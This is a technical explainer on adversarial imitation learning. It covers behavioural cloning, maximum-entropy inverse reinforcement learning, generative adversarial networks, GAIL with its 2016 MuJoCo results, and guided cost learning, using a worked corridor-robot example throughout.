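# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning

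## Learning from demonstrations: the terms and the problem

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as an animated character or a walking robot, to imitate recorded expert behaviour. These methods train a policy, which chooses the agent's actions, against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample of behaviour came from the expert rather than the policy. The discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward, so the policy improves by producing behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

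The two best-known methods of this kind are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). GAIL aims only to learn a policy that acts like the expert. AIRL also aims to recover a reward function that describes the expert's goal and would still produce the right behaviour if the environment changed. Both apply a technique first developed for generating images to the older problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does.

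### States, actions and rewards

A small robot moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a charger on square 4. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are a step left and a step right. The dynamics give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. In this corridor, a step right from square 2 always leads to square 3, and a step left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot on square 1, so the dynamics are deterministic. On a slippery floor, a step right from square 2 might succeed nine times in ten, and the dynamics would be stochastic. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode.

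A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent learns to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square 1 to the charger gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it bumps into the wall first, it arrives one step later and gets 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and in the corridor that means always stepping right. Some papers use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so a cost of 1 per step is the same as a reward of −1.

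Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy that earns high reward, but someone has to write the reward function first, which can be hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg into a hole, with camera images as the only input, needs a non-trivial reward function. Demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a reward function for it. In the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues divide the methods that learn from demonstrations into those that copy the behaviour directly and those that infer the objective behind it.

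### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning copies the expert directly by training a policy with supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct answer. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project in which a network with one hidden layer of five units learned to map images to driving actions. According to Osa and colleagues, the system drove itself across North America.

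A cloned policy's errors can compound because its own actions determine which states it meets next. Recordings of a good driver show the car in the middle of the lane. If a cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves nearer the edge, where the policy has few examples to learn from, so another error becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound on this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, and each step has a cost of at most 1, then over T steps its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because there are T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can raise the cost of every remaining step. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that each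 affected only one step would add at most 0.1.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner, has the expert label the states it reached, adds these to the data and trains again. The excess cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. The expert must stay available during training to label new states.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss keeps the growth of the gap to the expert linear in T when the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every time step. This loss is the negative log of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as episodes grew longer, with rewards scaled so that episode length alone could not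 widen it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without such assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task for any method that learns from the recordings alone, while for discrete actions, such as the tokens of a language model, the growth is at most polynomial. The exponential result seems to conflict with Foster and colleagues' walker, which also has continuous actions. Part of the explanation is that their guarantee measures the distance between clone and expert in a way that, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*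 (2025), is not feasible to estimate for continuous control. The exponential growth is also a worst case, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* finds that plain cloning avoids it if the expert's data are spread out enough. Recent attempts to fix the problem still use cloning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a proof that training a policy to predict the expert's actions from past states reduces the compounding.

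Adversarial imitation runs the policy in the environment during training, without querying the expert again, so the lower bounds for learning from recordings alone do not apply. If the policy drifts into states the expert never visited, it becomes easy to distinguish from the expert, so its reward falls.

### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings but looks for a reward function that explains them. A reward can be useful where a copied policy is not, for instance for a robot with a different body. However, the recordings leave the reward ambiguous in two ways.

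Many policies fit the same demonstrations. If every recording in the corridor begins on square 2, the data contain nothing about square 1, so a policy that steps left on square 1 fits as well as one that steps right.

Many rewards also fit the same policy. A reward of 1 for reaching the charger makes "always step right" optimal, and so does a reward of −1 for every step. A reward of zero everywhere does too, because it makes every policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and then had to use rules of thumb to choose among them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that one of these was a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states.

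Ng, Harada and Russell described a large part of this freedom exactly in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that the optimal policy stays the same for any Φ. Adding such a term to the reward is called reward shaping. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the charger, so that it is −3, −2, −1 and 0 on squares 1 to 4. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for the three steps to the right are now 1.2, 1.1 and 2 instead of 0, 0 and 1, and the return of the direct walk rises from 0.81 to 3.81. Every other walk from square 1 to the charger also gains exactly 3, because the added terms cancel along the way and leave only −Φ of the starting square. The ranking of the walks therefore stays the same, even though the original reward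 is positive only on reaching the charger and the new one is positive for every step toward it.

According to the theorem as Fu and colleagues report it, these changes and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to a reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown. An IRL method given only an optimal agent's behaviour therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions unless the set of possible rewards is restricted.

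### The maximum-entropy model

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops the assumption that the expert is perfect. In its place it puts a probability for every trajectory τ that the dynamics permit. When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the model is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, discounted if need be, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. IRL then becomes a statistical fit: find the reward under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The main computational obstacle is Z, because in any large environment nobody can list all the trajectories.

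Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting. The direct walk totals −3 and the walk that first bumps into the wall totals −4, so the direct walk is e (about 2.7) times as probable. If the penalty per step doubles, the ratio becomes about 7.4. Mistakes are possible under this model but become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward, which suits human demonstrators, who seldom act optimally.

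The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy: among all the distributions consistent with the data, choose the most random one, since any other would assume something that the data do not contain. Applied to policies, the principle removes the ambiguity about which policy a reward implies, for each reward now yields exactly one. The policy follows from "soft" versions of two standard quantities in reinforcement learning. The soft Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the state to which it leads. The soft value of a state combines the Q-values of the actions available there, with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials in place of the usual maximum:

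Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′)),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a.

The soft advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the policy gives each action the probability exp A(s, a). If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the soft value is about 2.31, the advantages are about −0.31 and −1.31, and the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. An ordinary advantage compares an action's Q-value with the policy's average Q-value in the same state. The soft advantage adds a bonus for randomness to that average before making the comparison.

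The ambiguity about rewards shrinks but does not go away. The all-zero reward no longer explains every behavior, because it would make all of the robot's trajectories equally probable, and a purposeful expert does not behave like that. The size of the reward also matters now, as the doubled charge showed. However, Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping still does not change the policy, because it lowers the soft Q-values and the soft value of a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves the advantages unchanged. Even perfect knowledge of a maximum-entropy expert's policy would therefore not be enough to distinguish its reward from any shaped version of it.

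The formula above for whole trajectories is valid only when the dynamics are deterministic. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a traveller who can take a long, sure path to a goal or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a penalty of 100. Multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities gives a model in which the traveller can, in effect, choose to be lucky by giving up log 2 of reward. This model may predict the shortcut even though the safe path is better on average. Maximum *causal* entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, not the randomness in the environment. The soft values above belong to this causal version, so they remain valid when the dynamics are random.

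### Generative adversarial networks

The adversarial half of the method comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced generative adversarial networks. The goal is to produce new samples that resemble a set of data, such as images of handwritten digits. A generator turns random noise into samples. A discriminator D receives both real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each sample x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

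The discriminator learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L(D) = −(average of log D(x) over real samples) − (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples).

Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A real sample adds about 0.01 if D assigns it 0.99, but about 4.6 if D assigns it 0.01. The generator is trained to produce samples that raise this loss. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues often had it maximise log D(x) instead, because the original objective gives it almost no gradient early in training, when the fakes are obvious.

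Write p(x) for the probability of a sample under the real data and q(x) for its probability under the generator. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The optimal discriminator assigns 0.75 to a sample that is three times as probable under the data as under the generator. In general, D/(1 − D) gives the ratio of the two probabilities. The optimal discriminator's loss is log 4 − 2·JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences (expected log-ratios of probabilities) of p and of q from their even mixture, and it is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. A generator that maximizes the optimal discriminator's loss therefore reproduces the data distribution, and D is then 1/2 for every sample.

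In adversarial imitation, the expert's behaviour serves as the real data and the policy serves as the generator. The policy usually cannot be trained by passing gradients back through the discriminator, because its actions take effect through an environment whose dynamics are unknown. Instead, it is trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward at each step computed from the discriminator's output. GAIL uses this scheme to train the policy to visit each state-action pair as often as the expert does. AIRL builds the policy's known action probabilities into the discriminator to try to isolate a reward function.

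When a policy trained on a discriminator's output comes to act like the expert, there is reason to doubt that the discriminator has learned the expert's reward. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert from one policy at one stage of training, and the features that identify an expert need not be what the expert is trying to achieve. Fu and colleagues note that when GAIL reaches its optimum, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The reward is then the same for every action, and in episodes of fixed length a constant reward makes every policy optimal, just as the all-zero reward does.

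## Generative adversarial imitation learning: copying behaviour without recovering a reward

Many IRL algorithms run reinforcement learning to completion every time they adjust the reward, although the user often wants only the final policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) developed GAIL to train that policy directly. They found that running IRL, and then running reinforcement learning on the reward it recovers, produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action there about as often as the expert does.

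### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted count of how often it visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t.

In the corridor example, γ = 0.9 and the expert starts on square 1 and always steps right. Ho and Ermon assume that episodes never end, so here the robot stays on the charger once it arrives. The step right from square 1 has a count of 1, the step from square 2 has 0.9, the step from square 3 has 0.81, and resting on the charger has the remaining 7.29. The counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, as they do for every policy. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020)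 multiplies them by 1 − γ, which turns them into a probability distribution. The return is the sum of each pair's reward times its count. Only the step right from square 3 earns the reward of 1, so the return is 0.81, as before.

A learner that steps left or right with equal probability on square 1 and always steps right elsewhere has counts of 0.91 for each of the two actions on square 1, 0.82 for the step from square 2, 0.74 for the step from square 3 and 6.63 for resting. Dividing an action's count by the total for its square gives the policy's probability of taking that action, which for each action on square 1 is 0.91/1.82, or 1/2. A theorem by Syed and colleagues, on which Ho and Ermon rely, establishes this in general, so each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The division is 0/0 in states that the policy never reaches, but its choices there don't affect its behaviour.

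A set of counts is valid only if the total for each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. For the learner on square 1, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.82. These conditions are linear equations, so any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, which makes the set convex. The expected cost is linear in the counts, and Ho and Ermon prove that the causal entropy is strictly concave in them. The search over policies therefore becomes a convex optimisation problem.

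### IRL as a matching problem

Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a cost under which the expert does better than other policies. Ho and Ermon let the cost c be any function of state and action, and add a convex penalty ψ(c), the regulariser, because such a large family of costs would otherwise overfit a finite set of demonstrations. If H(π) is the causal entropy of a policy, IRL solves

maximise over c: min over π of [expected cost of π − H(π)] − expected cost of the expert − ψ(c).

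Reinforcement learning then takes the winning cost and returns the policy that minimises expected cost minus entropy.

With ρ for the learner's occupancy measure and ρ_E for the expert's, a single function describes the whole procedure:

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) + Σ c(s, a) × (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) − ψ(c).

IRL chooses the c for which the minimum of L over ρ is as high as possible. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the set of valid occupancy measures is convex and compact, so a minimax theorem applies: choosing ρ first and c second leads to the same solution, a saddle point of L. IRL finds the cost at the saddle point, and reinforcement learning on that cost finds the occupancy measure there. Because L is strictly convex in ρ, there is only one such occupancy measure. It is therefore possible to skip IRL and solve

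minimise over π: ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over c of [Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) − ψ(c)].

ψ*, the convex conjugate of the regulariser ψ, measures how far the learner's counts are from the expert's. The choice of ψ determines how this difference is measured.

If ψ is constant, the cost can be any function. Raising the cost of a pair that the learner visits more often than the expert increases L without limit, as does lowering the cost of a pair it visits less often. The maximum over c is therefore finite only if ρ = ρ_E, so the policy must match the expert exactly. The cost is the dual variable (the Lagrange multiplier) of the constraint ρ = ρ_E, and it rises for pairs the learner visits too often. Older IRL algorithms, such as the one by Ziebart and colleagues, fix the cost, solve a full reinforcement learning problem, adjust the cost and repeat.

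One NIPS reviewer of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) called its argument for the constant regulariser "quite sloppy" and asked under what conditions this kind of duality holds. The conditions matter when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Under any finite cost, the maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so it can match such an expert only in the limit as costs grow without bound. Another reviewer asked whether the theory carries over to continuous states and actions. Ho and Ermon prove it for finite ones, although most of their experiments use continuous ones.

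### Choosing the regulariser

Exact matching fails in practice because the demonstrations are a finite sample. In a large environment, they leave out almost every state-action pair, so a constant regulariser would prevent the learner from visiting any of the missing pairs. The optimisation problem would also have one constraint for each pair.

Apprenticeship learning, an older family of methods, corresponds to a regulariser that is zero for costs in a chosen set and infinite for all others. The set usually contains weighted sums of a few hand-picked features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the middle of the lane. With Abbeel and Ng's set, the learner matches the expert's average features. With Syed and Schapire's set, it minimises the worst excess over the expert on any single feature. If the expert's true cost lies in the set, a learner that does at least as well as the expert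 on every cost in the set also does so on the true cost. If the true cost lies outside the set, this guarantee no longer holds, and a learner that matches a good driver's average speed and lane position may still drive badly.

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that neither forbids unseen pairs nor needs hand-picked features. Theirs allows any cost that is negative everywhere and charges, for each of the expert's state-action pairs, the penalty

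g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

The formula is easier to understand after a change of variable. Write c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes −log D − log(1 − D), which is smallest at D = 1/2 and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1. When this goes into the definition of ψ*, the terms −ρ_E log(1 − D) and +ρ_E log(1 − D) cancel, which leaves

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) = max over D of [Σ ρ(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)) + Σ ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a)].

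This is the negative of the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, so finding the best cost is equivalent to training the best classifier of state-action pairs. The optimal discriminator's loss is log 4 − 2·JSD, so with normalised occupancy measures ψ* is 2·JSD(ρ, ρ_E) − log 4 and reaches its minimum only when the learner matches the expert. Ho and Ermon also show how to build a regulariser from any other strictly decreasing convex classification loss, which gives a method based on a different divergence.

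The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not by itself solve the problem of missing data, because an unrestricted discriminator could memorise the recorded pairs and reject everything else, just as exact matching does. The practical method depends on the discriminator being a neural network that gives similar outputs for similar pairs, so that the learner is rewarded for coming close to the recordings.

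### The algorithm

GAIL minimises 2·JSD(ρ, ρ_E) − λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. It starts with randomly initialised networks for the policy and the discriminator and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the policy's.
3. Give each recorded step the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), estimate the return of each action from the rewards that follow it, and take one policy step that makes actions with higher returns more probable.

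A state-action pair with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.3, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.11. The reward is never negative, which can favour long episodes, as a later section explains. The return in step 3 includes later rewards, so an action that looks expert-like but takes the car toward the edge of the road gets a low return.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. The limit helps because estimates from a batch of trajectories are noisy, and one large step in the wrong direction could ruin the policy. GAIL needs less computation per update than older IRL algorithms because it takes a single policy step for each change in the cost function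 instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from a two-jointed arm to a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The expert in each task was a policy they had trained with TRPO on the task's true reward. From it they sampled datasets of 1 to 10 recordings for the classic tasks, 4 to 25 for most of the others and 80 to 240 for the humanoid, with about 50 state-action pairs in each recording.

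The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning: feature expectation matching (FEM), which uses Abbeel and Ng's set of costs, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), which uses Syed and Schapire's set. All the policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The scores below are average returns under the task's true reward, which none of the imitation methods received.

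| Task | Recordings | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
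| Walker | 25 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,145 | 10,362 |

GAIL's advantage is largest when data are scarce. With four recordings of HalfCheetah, a running two-legged figure, cloning scored below zero while GAIL matched the expert. On the classic tasks, FEM scored slightly higher than GAIL in four of the twelve settings, although the paper describes GAIL as always the best.

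On Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. The expert scored −4.1 and a random policy −43.2. With four recordings, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL scored −67.2, worse than random. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32.4. With 11 recordings, the two methods were about level. With 18, cloning scored −4.8, compared with −8.3 for GAIL without the bonus and −5.0 for GAIL with the best of the bonuses tried.

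One NIPS reviewer complained that the paper did not analyse this failure. The length of the recordings may explain it. A Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so a recording of about 50 pairs covers all of it, and errors have little time to compound. On cartpole the expert keeps the pole up for 200 steps, and the walking and running tasks last longer still, so their recordings contain only a sample of each episode. Having fewer pairs also makes supervised learning harder. With four recordings, cloning had about 200 pairs and trained on 70% of them, keeping the rest for validation. GAIL had the same 200 pairs but could also practise in the simulator. Ho and Ermon did not test cloning on complete episodes, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from the small datasets. One of the cloning runs that Foster and colleagues examined on a simulated walker used 500 recordings of 500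 steps, or 250,000 pairs, while the largest walker dataset in Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper had 1,250.

The results on the larger tasks also have less statistical support than the table suggests. For the classic tasks and Reacher, Ho and Ermon averaged over seven policies trained from different random starting points. For the other five tasks, they report variation only over 50 runs of the trained policy, so luck in training could account for some differences. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 recordings but only 1,264 with 18, which is hard to explain any other way.

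GAIL needs few demonstrations but many simulated steps. It used 25 million steps on most of the MuJoCo tasks and 75 million on the humanoid, while cloning used none. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that TRPO needed about as many steps to learn from the true reward, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. A NIPS reviewer called the number of steps the method's major limitation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that trial and error can be dangerous on physical machines. Later versions use off-policy training to reduce the number of steps.

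This drawback matters less when the project needs a simulator anyway. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used GAIL to learn models of human drivers from recordings of highway traffic, so that self-driving cars could be tested against realistic traffic in simulation. They found it difficult to give GAIL specific knowledge about driving through demonstrations alone, so they added terms to its reward.

### GAIL and cloning in later theory

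Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation remain the two main approaches to learning from recorded states and actions, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). Ho and Ermon attributed the weakness of cloning to compounding errors. As the previous section explained, Foster and colleagues have since shown that with the logarithmic loss the errors need not compound as badly as the older bound implies. However, they mainly compare cloning with methods that query the expert, such as DAgger. They treat GAIL's setting separately, noting that other work has proved a better dependence on task length there.

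One of their negative results does apply to GAIL. They construct a problem with two states and two actions in which every imitation method falls short of the expert by an amount at least proportional to T/n, where T is the number of steps and n the number of recordings, even if the method knows the dynamics and can ask the expert for more actions. GAIL can do neither, so it cannot do better on this problem. Cloning already achieves the rate T/n when the expert is deterministic, follows the same rule at every step and belongs to the set of policies that the learner can represent. Under these conditions, running the policy in the environment gives no general advantage in how errors grow with T.

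Outside these conditions, access to the environment can make up for missing demonstrations. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) describes Mimic-MD, an algorithm that reduces the number of recordings needed by a factor of √T, or 10 for a task of 100 steps. MB-TAIL, a later method, reaches the best possible rate for large datasets and only needs to run trajectories, without knowing the dynamics in advance. Access to the environment also allows imitation of an expert whose actions are missing from the recordings, which cloning cannot do because it would have nothing to predict.

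A stochastic expert is harder to clone. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives Foster and colleagues' bounds on the gap to the expert as T·log|Π|/n for a deterministic expert and T·√(log|Π|/n) for a stochastic one, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Halving the bound takes twice as many recordings in the first case and four times as many in the second.

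*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds the same two rates for an adversarial method that also learns a model of the environment. With a deterministic expert, however, cloning always has the faster rate, while the adversarial method can have the slower one. The paper attributes this to cloning estimating the expert's rule for choosing actions, which a deterministic expert reveals without noise. An adversarial method instead compares how the expert and the learner behave in the environment, so chance events in the recordings add noise to the comparison even if the expert's choices are fixed.

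In these two bounds, the number of recordings needed also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies for cloning, and with a similar measure of the set of candidate rewards for the adversarial method. An adversarial method is therefore more promising when the goal is simple but the behaviour that achieves it is complicated. These guarantees concern algorithms built for analysis, not GAIL as Ho and Ermon ran it, so they do not establish which method would work better on a given robot.

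### Why GAIL yields no reward

For a fixed policy, the optimal discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), as in any generative adversarial network, so GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ). This reward depends only on the ratio of the expert's count, ρ_E, to the current policy's count, ρ.

In the corridor, the expert always steps right, while the learner sometimes steps left on square 1. On every pair that both visit, the expert's count is 1.1 times the learner's, so each earns a reward of 0.74. The step left on square 1 earns 0 because the expert never takes it. This reward is enough to teach the learner to stop stepping left. But the step that reaches the charger earns no more than the step from square 1 to square 2, so the reward doesn't identify the charger as the goal. Once the learner always steps right, the ratio is 1, D is 1/2 and every pair earns log 2, or about 0.69. Neither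 now steps left on square 1, so the formula gives 0/0 for that pair, and the network's output for it depends on earlier training.

Fu and colleagues therefore call the discriminator "unsuitable as a reward". Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They argue that GAIL trains its policy on a cost learned through maximum-entropy IRL, but the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered, so the user discards the discriminator and keeps the policy.

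For any given policy, the optimal discriminator D satisfies log D − log(1 − D) = log ρ_E − log ρ. The first term contains what the discriminator has learned about the expert, but an unstructured network outputs only the difference between the two terms. As the policy improves, the second term cancels the first, so by the end of training the information about the expert is in the policy.

The discriminator D converges to exactly 1/2 only without the entropy bonus. If the bonus's weight λ is positive, the learner generally stays slightly more random than the expert, so D stays slightly away from 1/2. The learned policy is optimal for the resulting reward plus the same bonus, as the duality argument implies. This reward approaches a constant as λ approaches zero, and Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher.

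## How a discriminator can contain a reward: the equivalence with maximum-entropy IRL

GAIL's discriminator settles at 1/2 because an unstructured network learns only the ratio between the expert's probability and the policy's. There is no need to learn the policy's probability, since the policy network computes it for every action it takes. A discriminator given these probabilities has to learn only the expert's, which under the maximum-entropy model amounts to learning a reward. Finn and colleagues worked this out in 2016 and found that a generative adversarial network built this way is the same algorithm as guided cost learning, an IRL method from the same year.

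### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) developed the method in *Guided Cost Learning* for robots whose dynamics are unknown. In terms of a cost c, the maximum-entropy model gives a trajectory the probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, and fitting the cost to demonstrations means minimising

L(c) = (average of c(τ) over the demonstrations) + log Z.

The average falls when the network lowers the cost of the demonstrated trajectories. But Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all trajectories, so log Z rises if the network lowers costs everywhere. Ziebart and colleagues computed Z exactly with dynamic programming, which is practical only in small, discrete environments with known dynamics.

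Importance sampling turns the sum into an average that samples can estimate. For any distribution q that gives every trajectory some probability,

Z = average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over trajectories drawn from q.

Dividing by q corrects for how often q samples each trajectory. Suppose that only two trajectories are possible, A with a cost of 0 and B with a cost of log 4. Then exp(−c) is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, so Z is 1.25 and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. If q draws them equally often, each A contributes 2 to the average of exp(−c)/q and each B contributes 0.5, so the average tends to 1.25. If q draws A only once in a hundred times, each A contributes 100 and each B about 0.25. The average still tends to 1.25, but about nine in ten batches of ten samples contain no A, and these give an estimate of about 0.25. If q draws A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, every sample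 contributes exactly 1.25, so a single sample gives Z exactly.

The best distribution to sample from is therefore the one the model itself defines, and it changes with every change to the cost. Earlier methods used a fixed q. Relative entropy IRL sampled uniformly, and path integral IRL sampled near the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel trained a policy to supply the samples, using the current cost minus an entropy bonus as its objective. The distribution that minimises this objective is exp(−c)/Z, exactly the one that makes the estimate of Z accurate. The algorithm repeats these steps:

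1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to a store.
2. Update the cost network on the demonstrations and the stored samples. The update lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples in proportion to their importance weights, exp(−c)/q.
3. Improve the policy on the new cost, with a limit on how far it can move in one step.

Like GAIL, guided cost learning changes the cost while the policy is still learning. Its policies set each motor's torque to a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, which makes q easy to compute.

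The samples also have to include the demonstrations. Without them, the loss often had no lower limit when the batches were small. If no sample lies near a demonstrated trajectory, the network can lower that trajectory's cost indefinitely without raising the estimate of log Z. Including the demonstrations makes the estimate rise as their cost falls. The importance weights then require the probability of each demonstration under the expert, which is unknown, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

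They tested the method on a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations drawn from distributions they had chosen themselves. The learned trajectories came close to the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 when the importance weights used the demonstrations' true probabilities and 273 when they used the Gaussian fit. Without importance weights, the method found the right average path but made the spread too wide. Without the entropy bonus, the spread collapsed to zero. The test compared trajectories, not costs, so it is only indirect evidence that the method recovers the right cost.

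### Results in simulation and on a robot

The simulated tasks were steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-jointed arm and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-jointed arm. A policy trained on a known cost supplied 20 to 40 expert demonstrations per task. The learned costs were neural networks with 3,000 to 16,000 parameters that took the raw state as input. Finn, Levine and Abbeel compared their method with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, both extended to neural networks, and found that it could learn harder tasks than either. Giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution.

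A cost with thousands of parameters leaves the problem even more ambiguous than a weighted sum of a few features does. Finn, Levine and Abbeel therefore added two penalties, one on abrupt changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory and one on costs that rise during a demonstration. The penalty on rising costs builds in the assumption that the demonstrator makes steady progress toward a goal. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, the arm failed to insert the peg.

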